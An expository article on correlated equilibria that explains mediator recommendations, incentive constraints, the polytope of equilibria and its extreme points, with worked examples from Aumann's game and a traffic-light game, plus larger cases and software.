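# Which outcomes a mediator can implement: supports and extreme points of the set of correlated equilibria

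## What a mediator can do: recommendations, incentives and correlated equilibrium

A mediator can coordinate people by picking a combination of actions at random, with odds that everyone knows, and privately telling each person their own action, which they are free to ignore. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by doing something else, given what they have been told and assuming that the others comply. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) illustrates this with a traffic light. Each driver sees only their own signal and could ignore it, but a driver who sees red has a reason to wait because the cross traffic probably has green.

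The concept belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Robert Aumann introduced it in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). In *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a survey written for that paper's fiftieth anniversary, Forges and Ray (2024) point out that Aumann had a wider purpose. He wanted to know what happens when players base their choices on events such as horse races and elections, about whose odds they may disagree. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann concentrated on players who agree about the odds and wrote the definition in the form that most later work uses.

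### A game without a mediator

A finite game has finitely many players, finitely many actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every action profile. An action profile is one action for each player, so with two players it is one cell of a table. The players choose at the same time. Payoffs are numbers that already reflect attitudes to risk, so a player who is uncertain about the outcome prefers the option with the higher expected payoff.

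The running example is a version of a game from Aumann's 1974 paper, with the payoffs used in *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The game can be read as two drivers meeting at a crossing. Top and Left mean driving on, and Bottom and Right mean giving way. If both drivers give way, each gets 3. If only one drives on, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both drive on, each gets 0.

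A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over one's own actions, and players who use mixed strategies randomize independently. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Aumann's game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), neither player randomizes, and one driver goes while the other yields. In the third, each player chooses by tossing their own fair coin. If the column player does this, Top gives the row player 0 or 4 with equal probability, and Bottom gives 1 or 3. Both average 2, so the row player cannot gain by switching from the coin toss, and the same is true of the column player.

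The pure equilibria have a total payoff of 5, but they split it unevenly. The mixed equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a coin, is fair, but its total is only 4 because the drivers collide a quarter of the time. The profile (Bottom, Right) would give a total of 6, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by switching actions.

### Adding the mediator

The mediator first announces a probability for every action profile. It then draws one profile with those probabilities and tells each player only their own action in it. Each player is free to choose any action, and payoffs depend on the actions they choose. The mediator collects no information from the players and cannot punish them.

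Whether a player obeys depends on what the recommendation reveals about everyone else. Write $\mu(a)$ for the probability of profile $a$. Suppose player $i$ hears the action $a_i$, and let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions that the other players hear. If the mediator recommends $a_i$ with total probability $\mu_i(a_i)$, then player $i$ now gives $a_{-i}$ the probability $\mu(a_i,a_{-i})/\mu_i(a_i)$. Obeying has the expected payoff

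$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \frac{\mu(a_i,a_{-i})}{\mu_i(a_i)}\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff. Switching to another action $b_i$ changes the payoffs in this sum but not the probabilities, because the player's information is the same either way. So obeying is at least as good as switching when the sum with $u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$ is at least as large as the sum with $u_i(b_i,a_{-i})$. Both sides have the same denominator, and multiplying it away leaves

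$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0.$$

This is the incentive constraint for player $i$, recommendation $a_i$ and alternative $b_i$. There is one for every player and every ordered pair of that player's actions. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over action profiles that satisfies all of these constraints. The multiplication removes the unknown probabilities from the denominator, which makes the constraint linear in them. It also handles actions that the mediator never recommends, for which the constraint becomes $0 \ge 0$.

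In Aumann's game, write $p_{TL}$, $p_{TR}$, $p_{BL}$ and $p_{BR}$ for the probabilities of the four cells. A row player told to play Top compares $0\cdot p_{TL}+4p_{TR}$ from obeying with $1\cdot p_{TL}+3p_{TR}$ from switching to Bottom, and obeys if $p_{TR}\ge p_{TL}$. The other three recommendations give similar constraints. Together, the four constraints require that the two cells where one driver goes and the other yields, $TR$ and $BL$, are each at least as likely as $TL$ and at least as likely as $BR$.

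Now suppose the mediator puts probability 1/3 on each of (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3). A row player told to play Top knows that the column player was told to play Right, so obeying gives 4 and switching gives 3. A row player told to play Bottom considers Left and Right equally likely. Obeying gives the average of 1 and 3, and switching gives the average of 0 and 4. Both are 2, so the player is indifferent and has no reason to disobey. By symmetry, the same holds for the column player. Each player expects 8/3, and the total of 16/3 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium or any lottery over Nash equilibria.

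The mediator can break the tie with little loss in total payoff. If it puts 35% on each of (4,1) and (1,4) and 30% on (3,3), a player told to play Bottom expects about 1.92 from obeying and 1.85 from switching, and the players' expected total falls only from 5.33 to 5.30.

Recommending (3,3) with certainty fails because a row player who hears Bottom then knows that the column player has heard Right, and switches to Top for a payoff of 4. The constraint $p_{BL}\ge p_{BR}$ fails, since it would require $0\ge 1$. A driver is willing to give way only if they suspect that the other driver may go. For the same reason, the recommendations have to be private, and a mediator that can only speak publicly achieves less.

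The players also have to assign the same probabilities as the mediator to the recommendations. Aumann found that almost anything can happen if each player may hold different probabilities. In one example, whatever one player wins the other loses, yet both can expect to win 3 if their beliefs differ in the right way.

### Why recommending actions is enough

A mediator could send signals other than recommendations, such as coloured lights, hints or partial reports of what the others have heard. Aumann's original 1974 device, for example, draws A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether the draw was A, and the other learns only whether it was C. At the crossing, the row player drives on after A and yields otherwise, while the column player drives on after C and yields otherwise. A then leads to (4,1), B to (3,3) and C to (1,4), each with probability 1/3. This is the same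 distribution as in the previous paragraphs, obtained without recommendations.

A mediator can use recommendations to implement any outcome that can be implemented with private signals. Given a system of signals in which every player responds as well as they can to every signal, the mediator can replace each signal with the action the player would have chosen on receiving it. A player who hears "Bottom" then knows only that the original signal was one of those that led to Bottom. Bottom was at least as good as Top after each of those signals, so it is at least as good on average over them, and the player obeys. The distribution over action profiles is therefore unchanged. The converse holds because a recommendation is itself a private signal.

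Extra information can therefore only make the mediator's job harder. If the row player at the crossing could tell B from C, they would drive on after B and the arrangement would fail. Forges and Ray call the reduction to recommendations the canonical representation and note that it is a case of the revelation principle, a general result about designing rules for people with private information. They also cite Bach and Perea's caveat that although the two systems produce the same outcomes, the players' beliefs after hearing their messages may differ, as may the actions that are best given those beliefs.

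The same argument justifies correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Aumann showed that if players have a common prior over states of the world, and each always maximizes expected payoff given their private information, then the probability distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium, whatever that information is. So the limits on what a mediator can arrange also apply to what such players could do by themselves, as long as an outsider cannot see how they got their information and the model does not specify it.

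### The shape of the set

Because the incentive constraints are linear, the correlated equilibria of a game form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. In Aumann's game, a distribution over the four cells is four non-negative numbers that sum to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a solid tetrahedron. Each corner of the tetrahedron puts all the probability on one cell. Each incentive constraint cuts the tetrahedron along a plane and rules out the points on one side. The correlated equilibria are the points that remain after all four cuts.

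A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A polytope is a bounded convex set with finitely many flat sides, so making flat cuts through a tetrahedron leaves a polytope. With more players or actions, the same reasoning applies in more dimensions. In practice, convexity means that if players would obey either of two distributions, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which to use and they will obey the mixture, because the average of two inequalities that hold also holds.

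An extreme point, or vertex, of a convex set is a corner, meaning a point that is not a mixture of two other points of the set. Every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of the extreme points of the set of correlated equilibria, so a list of them describes the whole set. A face is the part of the polytope on which some of its inequalities hold with equality, so flat sides, edges and corners are all faces. For the traffic-light game, which has the same structure as Aumann's, Brandenburg and colleagues draw a solid with five vertices, nine edges and six triangular sides, like two three-sided pyramids glued together at the base. In Aumann's game, the three Nash equilibria are the corners of the shared base, and the distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each of three cells is one of the two tips.

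The support of a distribution is the set of action profiles that it gives positive probability. The coin-tossing Nash equilibrium has all four profiles in its support, and the tip just mentioned has three.

The polytope contains every Nash equilibrium. If the mediator draws each player's action independently, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from a recommendation, and the incentive constraint requires only that every action a player uses be a best reply to the others' mixed strategies. This is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium, so a Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are statistically independent. Mixing equilibria usually destroys this independence. For example, a mediator can produce a correlated equilibrium by tossing one coin to choose between (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), but two drivers tossing separate coins could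 not reproduce it.

The polytope is never empty. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. But his proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which a set defined by linear inequalities should not need. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gives an elementary proof from linear duality, the theory that pairs every system of linear inequalities with a second system that certifies whether the first has a solution. Von Stengel's lecture *Correlated Equilibria* presents the proof as a zero-sum game between the mediator and an adversary. The mediator picks an action profile. The adversary picks a player and a switch from one action to another, and pays the mediator whatever that player would lose by switching. A randomized strategy for the mediator is a correlated equilibrium exactly when it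 never gives the mediator an expected loss, whatever the adversary picks. By the minimax theorem, such a strategy exists if the mediator can break even against any randomized plan of switches it knows in advance. A plan of switches moves each player at random from action to action, and some probability distribution over that player's actions is unchanged by these moves. If the mediator draws each player's action independently from that player's distribution, the switches gain nothing on average.

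### Three meanings of "implement"

Someone who asks whether a mediator can implement an outcome may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

Some action profiles can occur in a correlated equilibrium even though nobody would obey a mediator who always recommended them. In Aumann's game, (Bottom, Right) can occur with probability up to 1/3, and so can the collision at (Top, Left). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has one action that is better whatever the opponent does, so neither follows a recommendation to do anything else, and only one profile can occur. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, proved that a profile has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium exactly when it is jointly coherent, meaning that an outside bettor cannot make a riskless profit against it from the bets that the players' choices imply.

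To tell whether players will obey a particular distribution, we have to check the incentive constraints, not just the support. Players obey when (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3) each have probability one third. If the probabilities are instead 30%, 30% and 40%, the support is the same, but a player told to give way (Bottom or Right) finds it too likely that the other will also give way, and so drives on.

*Can the players get these expected payoffs?* Here the distribution matters only for the payoffs it gives. Putting 5/6 on (3,3) and 1/6 on (0,0) would give each player 2.5, but neither would obey the recommendations. Both would obey a fair coin toss between (4,1) and (1,4), which also gives each player 2.5. No correlated equilibrium gives each player an average of 3, because the total payoff is at most $5+p_{BR}$ and $p_{BR}$ cannot exceed 1/3. Rudov and colleagues describe the set of reachable payoffs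 as a projection of the polytope, something like its shadow, so an extreme point of the polytope need not fall on the boundary of the payoff set. The coin-tossing Nash equilibrium is an extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria, yet its payoffs of 2 each lie in the interior of the payoff set, and the mediator can give both players more.

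## Writing out the set of correlated equilibria and finding its extreme points

The incentive constraints describe the polytope completely, but it is hard to see from them which distributions it contains. A list of extreme points is easier to use, because every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of them. The constraints come directly from the payoff table, but finding the extreme points takes more work. The calculation fits on half a page for two players with two actions each, but even slightly larger games need a computer.

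### From the payoff table to the inequalities

Start with one unknown for each action profile, namely its probability. If the players have $m_1,\dots,m_n$ actions, there are $D=m_1\times\cdots\times m_n$ unknowns. Next come the incentive constraints. A player with $m$ actions can hear $m$ different recommendations and has $m-1$ alternatives to each, so that player contributes $m(m-1)$ constraints. The whole game has

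$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(m_i-1)$$

of them. In the constraint for player $i$, recommendation $a_i$ and alternative $b_i$, the coefficient of a profile containing $a_i$ is the payoff that the player would lose there by switching to $b_i$. All other profiles have coefficient zero. Finally, every unknown must be at least zero, and together they must sum to one.

A game with two players and three actions per player has 9 unknowns and 12 incentive constraints. A game with ten players and two actions per player has 1,024 unknowns but only 20 incentive constraints.

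The coefficients are differences between payoffs of the same player, so the set of correlated equilibria does not change if we multiply all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or add a constant to all of that player's payoffs against one particular action of the opponent. Peeters and Potters (1999), in *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria*, use this to simplify two-player games before solving them. In Aumann's game, all that matters about the row player is that Top's payoff is 1 lower than Bottom's against Left and 1 higher against Right. The mediator can therefore work out who will obey without comparing one player's payoffs with another's.

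### A test for extreme points

A constraint is tight at a distribution if it holds there with equality. A correlated equilibrium is an extreme point exactly when its tight constraints, read as equations, have no other solution that sums to one. These constraints include the non-negativity constraint for every profile with probability zero.

To see why, suppose that the equations have another solution $\nu$ besides the correlated equilibrium $\mu$. We can move a small distance from $\mu$ towards $\nu$, or the same distance in the opposite direction. The tight constraints stay tight in both directions because they are linear. The other constraints have slack, so they still hold if the step is small enough. Both new points are therefore correlated equilibria, and $\mu$ is their midpoint, so it is not extreme.

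Suppose instead that $\mu$ is the only solution and is a mixture of two correlated equilibria. A constraint that is tight at $\mu$ must be tight at both of them, because an average of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero. Both equilibria therefore solve the same equations as $\mu$, so both equal $\mu$.

There are $D$ unknowns and one equation for the total, so a unique solution requires $D-1$ further independent tight constraints. The distribution from the previous section that puts 35% on each of (4,1) and (1,4) and 30% on (3,3) has only one, the zero probability of a collision, so it is not extreme. It is the average of two other distributions that the players would also obey. One puts 34% on (4,1) and 36% on (1,4), the other swaps these two percentages, and both put 30% on (3,3).

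### The five extreme points of Aumann's game

Write $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the probabilities of (0,0), (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3). In this notation, the incentive constraints from the previous section are

$$b\ge a,\qquad c\ge d,\qquad c\ge a,\qquad b\ge d,$$

where the first pair is the row player's and the second pair the column player's. The conditions $b\ge 0$ and $c\ge 0$ follow from the others and can go. That leaves six inequalities, one for each triangular side of the solid.

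There are four unknowns, so an extreme point needs three independent tight constraints. It is enough to go through the cases for $a$ and $d$.

- If $a=d=0$, one more equality has to hold, and each of the four incentive constraints would make either $b$ or $c$ zero. The result is $(0,1,0,0)$ or $(0,0,1,0)$.
- If $a=0$ and $d>0$, then $b$ and $c$ are at least $d$, so neither can equal $a$. The two missing equalities must be $b=d$ and $c=d$, which gives $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$.
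- If $d=0$ and $a>0$, the same reasoning gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$.
- If $a$ and $d$ are both positive, three of the incentive constraints must be tight. Any three of them make all four probabilities equal, which gives $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$.

| Extreme point | (0,0) | (4,1) | (1,4) | (3,3) | Expected payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player drives on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 1 | yes |
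| Column player drives on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 4 | yes |
| Independent coin tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2, 2 | yes |
| No collision | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/3, 8/3 | no |
| Never both yielding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/3, 5/3 | no |

The last column comes from checking whether the players' actions are independent, which in a two-by-two table is true exactly when $ad=bc$. This equation holds in the first three rows and fails in the other two, where $ad=0$ and $bc=1/9$.

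In the last row, the two players' average payoff is lower than in any Nash equilibrium, but they still obey the mediator. A row player told to drive on thinks the column player is equally likely to drive on or yield, and expects 2 from either action. A row player told to yield knows that the column player will drive on, and so gets 1 by yielding instead of 0 by driving on.

Conversely, any correlated equilibrium of this game is a weighted average of the five extreme points, and the weights can be found by subtraction. If $d\ge a$, the coin tosses get weight $4a$, which accounts for all the probability of a collision. The no-collision point gets weight $3(d-a)$, which accounts for the remaining probability on (3,3). The two pure equilibria get the leftovers $b-d$ and $c-d$, which are nonnegative by the incentive constraints. For example, the 35–35–30 distribution puts weight 90% on the no-collision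 point and 5% on each pure equilibrium. If $a>d$, the never-both-yielding point replaces the no-collision point.

The three Nash equilibria all have $a=d$, so they lie in one plane, and the two other extreme points lie on opposite sides of it. The midpoint of these two points is $(\tfrac16,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac16)$, which is also a lottery over the Nash equilibria, with weight 2/3 on the coin-toss equilibrium and 1/6 on each pure equilibrium. The segment joining the two points therefore passes through the triangle formed by the Nash equilibria, so the solid is a double pyramid.

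### The same shape with other payoffs

In the traffic-light game of Brandenburg and colleagues, each driver gets −99 in a crash, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and every other payoff is 0. One calculation gives the polytopes of correlated equilibria for both this game and Aumann's. The two polytopes have the same shape, but their corners are in very different places.

Let $g$ be what a driver gains by going instead of stopping when the other driver stops. Let $\ell$ be what a driver loses by going instead of stopping when the other driver goes. With $r=g/\ell$, the constraints become $rb\ge a$, $rc\ge a$, $b\ge rd$ and $c\ge rd$. The two pure equilibria are always extreme points, and the other three are

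$$\frac{(r^2,\,r,\,r,\,1)}{(1+r)^2},\qquad \frac{(0,\,r,\,r,\,1)}{1+2r},\qquad \frac{(r,\,1,\,1,\,0)}{2+r}.$$

These are the mixed Nash equilibrium, the no-collision point and the never-both-stopping point. In Aumann's game $r$ is 1. In the traffic-light game it is 1/99, and the formulas give the vertices that Brandenburg and colleagues list:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10000},\tfrac{99}{10000},\tfrac{99}{10000},\tfrac{9801}{10000}\right),\quad \left(0,\tfrac{1}{101},\tfrac{1}{101},\tfrac{99}{101}\right),\quad \left(\tfrac{1}{199},\tfrac{99}{199},\tfrac{99}{199},0\right).$$

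The worse a crash would be, the smaller the risk needed to make a driver stop. At the no-collision point of the traffic-light game, a driver who sees red stops even though they think there is only a 1% chance that the other driver has green.

Extreme points with the same support can give high payoffs in one game and very low payoffs in another. The no-collision point has the highest total payoff in Aumann's game, but in the traffic-light game it gives each driver only 1/101, since both usually stop. A coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives each driver 1/2. *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions* (Kar, Ray and Serrano, 2005) shows that, in games like Aumann's, the no-collision point has the highest total if the players' payoffs add up to more when both yield than when only one does. Otherwise, no correlated equilibrium has a higher total than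 a lottery over the pure equilibria.

A distribution may also stop being extreme when the payoffs change. Aumann illustrated the concept in 1987 with payoffs of 6 each if both yield, 7 and 2 if one does, and 0 each if neither does. He also put probability 1/3 on each of the three cells without a collision. Here $g$ is 1 and $\ell$ is 2, so a player told to yield strictly prefers to obey. The only tight constraint is the zero on the collision, so the equal thirds are not an extreme point. They give each player 5. The extreme point with the same support puts 1/2 on both yielding and 1/4 on each of the other two cells, and gives each player 5.25.

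### Which two-by-two games give the mediator a choice

Most two-by-two games leave a mediator nothing to choose. Let $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_R$ be the row player's advantage from Top over Bottom, against Left and against Right. Let $\beta_T$ and $\beta_B$ be the column player's advantage from Left over Right, against Top and against Bottom. With $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the four cells as before, the row player's constraints are

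$$\alpha_L a+\alpha_R b\ge 0,\qquad -\alpha_L c-\alpha_R d\ge 0.$$

Peeters and Potters multiply the left one by $d$ and the right one by $b$ and add them. The terms in $\alpha_R$ cancel, which leaves

$$\alpha_L\,(ad-bc)\ge 0.$$

Similar steps give $\alpha_R(ad-bc)\le 0$, $\beta_T(ad-bc)\ge 0$ and $\beta_B(ad-bc)\le 0$. If the players' actions are correlated, $ad-bc$ is not zero, and its sign determines the signs of all four payoff differences. When $ad>bc$, Top is at least as good as Bottom against Left, and Left is at least as good as Right against Top, so (Top, Left) is a Nash equilibrium. The other two inequalities make (Bottom, Right) a Nash equilibrium too. When $ad<bc$, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) are both Nash equilibria. So if no two opposite cells of a two-by-two game are both Nash equilibria, the game's only correlated equilibria are its Nash equilibria.

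If none of the four differences is zero, only two shapes are possible.

- The polytope is a double pyramid if the game has two pure Nash equilibria. They then sit in opposite corners. In coordination games, such as two friends who prefer different concerts but want to go together, the players want to match. In games like Aumann's, each wants to do the opposite of the other.
- The polytope is a single point in every other case. Either some player has an action that is better whatever the opponent does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or the players chase each other around the table, as in matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ.

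Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* derives this classification geometrically and gives formulas for the five vertices. It also shows that the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs has either three or four corners. Aumann's game has four, because the payoffs of the coin-tossing equilibrium, (2,2), lie inside the region spanned by the payoffs of the other four extreme points. The traffic-light game has three, because two extreme points give both drivers 0 and the payoffs of the no-collision point lie inside the triangle formed by the rest.

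Two of the sixteen possible sign patterns for the four differences produce the double pyramid, so one two-by-two game in eight has it if all the payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Small changes in the payoffs do not alter the signs, so the double pyramid survives them. Peeters and Potters therefore overstate their result when they conclude that the correlated equilibria are just the mixtures of Nash equilibria in "almost all" two-by-two games.

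Peeters and Potters also found a shortcut to the two extreme points that are not Nash equilibria. Write the mixed Nash equilibrium as a table of four probabilities, delete one of the two cells that are not pure equilibria, and rescale the rest to sum to one. In their example the pure equilibria are on the main diagonal and the mixed equilibrium is

$$\frac1{90}\begin{pmatrix}8&28\\12&42\end{pmatrix}.$$

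Deleting the 12 leaves 8, 28 and 42, which sum to 78, so the extreme point has probabilities 8/78, 28/78 and 42/78. Deleting the 28 instead gives 8/62, 12/62 and 42/62. The shortcut works because all four incentive constraints are tight at the mixed equilibrium, and each compares one pure-equilibrium cell with one of the other cells. Deleting one of these other cells loosens the two constraints that contain it. The two constraints that remain tight and the new zero are the three equalities required for an extreme point.

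### How quickly the list grows

The method that worked for Aumann's game works in principle for any finite game. We choose $D-1$ constraints, solve them as equations together with the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and keep the solution if it is unique and satisfies the remaining constraints. A two-by-two game has eight inequalities, counting the redundant ones, and 56 ways to choose three of them. With two players and three actions each, there are 203,490 choices, and with four actions each there are about 40 billion. Good algorithms avoid most of this search, but they still have to output every extreme point.

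| Players' actions | Unknowns | Incentive constraints | Extreme points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 8 | 1, 5 or 11 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 to 119 among randomly drawn games whose polytope has the largest possible dimension |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 12 | 79 in one example |

The first two rows hold for games without payoff coincidences. Brandenburg and colleagues proved the result for two-by-three games by computer, checking the possible sign patterns of the payoff differences and of certain combinations of them. They also drew 100,000 random three-player games with two actions per player. Among those whose polytope has the largest possible dimension, they found 14,949 different shapes, so a short classification like the one for two-by-two games is unlikely.

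The three-by-three example comes from Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games*:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 12 | 15, 10 | 11, 13 |
| **Centre** | 5, 9 | 4, 15 | 19, 8 |
| **Bottom** | 18, 18 | 9, 17 | 13, 10 |

The polytope is eight-dimensional, with 79 vertices and 16 facets (seven-dimensional faces). The game has only three Nash equilibria: (Bottom, Left), one in which one player mixes Top and Centre while the other mixes Middle and Right, and one in which both players mix all three actions. So at least 76 of the vertices are not Nash equilibria. Only one vertex, the fully mixed Nash equilibrium, gives positive probability to all nine action profiles.

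The 79 vertices do not depend on the exact payoffs, which look arbitrary. Draisma and colleagues call a game generic if none of the determinants that govern how its constraints meet is zero by coincidence. Small enough changes to the payoffs of a generic game do not change how the vertices, edges and facets are arranged. This game is generic, so the set of correlated equilibria also has 79 vertices in every game with sufficiently similar payoffs.

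### A zero-sum game with millions of extreme points

*Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2018) shows that the set of correlated equilibria can have a very large number of extreme points even in a zero-sum game, where a mediator cannot raise one player's expected payoff without lowering the other's.

In their game, one player picks a number $x$ and the other a number $y$, each from a list of $n$ positive and $n$ negative numbers between −1 and 1. The second player pays $xy$ to the first. If each list contains only 1 and −1, this is matching pennies.

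A pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both players' numbers average zero. If the second player's number $y$ averaged more than zero, the first player would pick only positive numbers, and the second would then want negative ones. The simplest strategies that average zero mix one positive number with one negative number. Each player has $n^2$ such strategies, so there are $n^4$ extreme Nash equilibria, meaning those in which neither player's strategy is a mixture of other optimal strategies.

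A correlated equilibrium must meet the same condition after every recommendation, so the opponent's number must average zero given the number a player is told to play. Each player can secure an average payoff of at least zero by choosing the right sign, and since the payoffs sum to zero, both players average exactly zero. Each player's expected payoff is also zero after each recommendation, because a player who expected less would switch, and nonnegative expected payoffs can average to zero only if all of them are zero.

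To construct extreme points, Stein and colleagues draw closed paths on the grid of pairs $(x,y)$. Each step goes along a row or a column, alternately, to a number of the opposite sign. The path visits each row and column that it uses exactly twice. Every pair on the path gets a weight proportional to $1/|xy|$. With the numbers 1, ½, −½ and −1 for each player, one such path has these probabilities, in nineteenths:

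| | $y=1$ | $y=\tfrac12$ | $y=-\tfrac12$ | $y=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x=\tfrac12$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $x=-\tfrac12$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $x=-1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player told $x=1$ knows that the opponent was told 1 or −½, with −½ twice as likely, so the opponent's number is zero on average. The other rows and columns work the same way.

The uniqueness test shows that the distribution is extreme. In any solution with the same zeros, the weight on the top-left cell and the average in the first row determine the weight on the other cell in that row. That weight and the average in its column determine the next weight, and so on around the path until it closes. Every weight is therefore a fixed multiple of the top-left weight, which is itself determined because the weights sum to one.

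Counting the closed paths gives the number of extreme correlated equilibria:

$$e(n)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac1r\left(\frac{n!}{(n-r)!}\right)^4 .$$

The paths with $r=1$ have four cells and are the extreme Nash equilibria, and the rest are longer. For $n=2$ there are 24 extreme points, of which 16 are Nash equilibria. For $n=5$, when each player has ten actions, there are 97,712,625 extreme points, of which only 625 are Nash equilibria. Stein and colleagues conclude that listing extreme correlated equilibria is a poor way to find extreme Nash equilibria in two-player games, even though the list always contains them. Every extreme point in this game gives both players an expected payoff of zero, so someone who cares only about payoffs needs just one of them.

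If the players may choose any number between −1 and 1, a path can have any even number of steps in each direction, so there is no limit to how many pairs an extreme point can use, and some use infinitely many. To build one of these, Stein and colleagues replace the closed path with one that never returns to its starting point. They place a line segment in each of the four quadrants of the plane, with $|x|$ and $|y|$ both running from 0.2 to 0.8. In three quadrants, $|y|$ equals $|x|$. In the fourth, $|y|$ is $|x| + 1/\sqrt5$, wrapping around to 0.2 when it passes 0.8, so the segment there breaks into two pieces.

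Each trip around the four quadrants now shifts the size by $1/\sqrt5$ along an interval of length 0.6. The ratio of these two lengths is irrational, so the path never closes. Splitting the distribution into two different correlated equilibria would require splitting the interval into two parts, each of which the shift maps to itself. Because the ratio is irrational, no such split exists unless one part has length zero. This property, called ergodicity, makes the distribution an extreme point, as the closing of the path does in the finite game. If the ratio were rational, the path would close after finitely many trips, and the distribution would be a mixture of many distributions with finite support.

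Stein and colleagues prove that no finite collection of averages, including variances and covariances, can identify the correlated equilibria of the infinite example, although the averages of $x$ and $y$ are enough to tell whether independent strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If such a collection existed, there would be a limit on how many pairs an extreme point uses, and this game has no such limit. A mediator in a game with continuous choices therefore has to check what each recommendation reveals rather than rely on summary statistics of the joint distribution.

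### Software and common errors

Free software can carry out the whole procedure for small finite games. Brandenburg and colleagues provide code for SageMath, a general mathematics system, that takes the number of actions and the payoff table and returns the polytope. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that does the same in an algebra system. Its command `correlatedEquilibria` builds the polytope, and `vertices`, `facets` and `fVector` list the extreme points, the sides and the number of faces of each dimension. In the paper's worked example, the concert game, the friends get 3 and 2 at one concert, 2 and 3 at the other, and nothing if they go separately. The package returns five vertices, nine edges and six sides. A quick way to check this output is to start from the mixed equilibrium, which has probabilities 6/25, 9/25, 4/25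 and 6/25. Setting either the 4/25 or the 9/25 to zero and rescaling gives the two vertices that are not Nash equilibria.

Both programs can calculate in exact fractions, which is worth doing because the test for an extreme point depends on which constraints hold with equality, and rounding destroys equalities. In Aumann's game, for example, rounding 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 to 0.333, 0.333, 0.334, with the larger number on (3,3), produces a distribution that is not quite a correlated equilibrium. If the payoffs are fractions, the probabilities at every extreme point are too, because they solve linear equations with fractional coefficients, so rounding is unnecessary.

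We need to count independent equations, which means finding the rank of the system, because some tight constraints may follow from others. All four incentive constraints are tight at the coin-tossing equilibrium of Aumann's game, but only three are independent. In larger games, if the mediator never recommends an action, all of that action's incentive constraints reduce to $0\ge0$. They are tight, but they already follow from the zero probabilities.

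Ties in the payoffs cause a different problem, because a correct calculation can still be misleading. Suppose the row player in Aumann's game gets 0 in every cell and the column player's payoffs stay the same. The only incentive constraints left are $c\ge a$ and $b\ge d$, and the polytope is a tetrahedron whose four corners are all Nash equilibria. Peeters and Potters proved that whenever one player in a two-by-two game is always indifferent, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of Nash equilibria. But if the row player gets an extra 0.001 for choosing Top, Top is always better, the column player responds with Right, and the tetrahedron shrinks to a single point. When payoffs are estimates, it is therefore worth changing each tied payoff slightly in both directions and running the enumeration again.

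## Testing whether an action profile can ever be recommended

A mediator who wants a particular outcome, such as both drivers giving way, can find out with one calculation whether it can ever happen. The list of extreme points also contains the answer, because a profile can occur exactly when at least one extreme point gives it positive probability, but that list can have millions of entries.

### The largest probability a profile can have

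Call the profile $d$. The test looks for the correlated equilibrium that makes $d$ as likely as possible:

$$\text{maximize }\ \mu(d)\quad\text{subject to every incentive constraint},\quad \mu\ge 0,\quad \sum_a \mu(a)=1.$$

This is a linear program because the constraints and the quantity to maximize are both linear. Standard software solves such programs without listing the extreme points. A spreadsheet is enough for small games, and *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) sets up programs of this kind for Excel's Solver tool.

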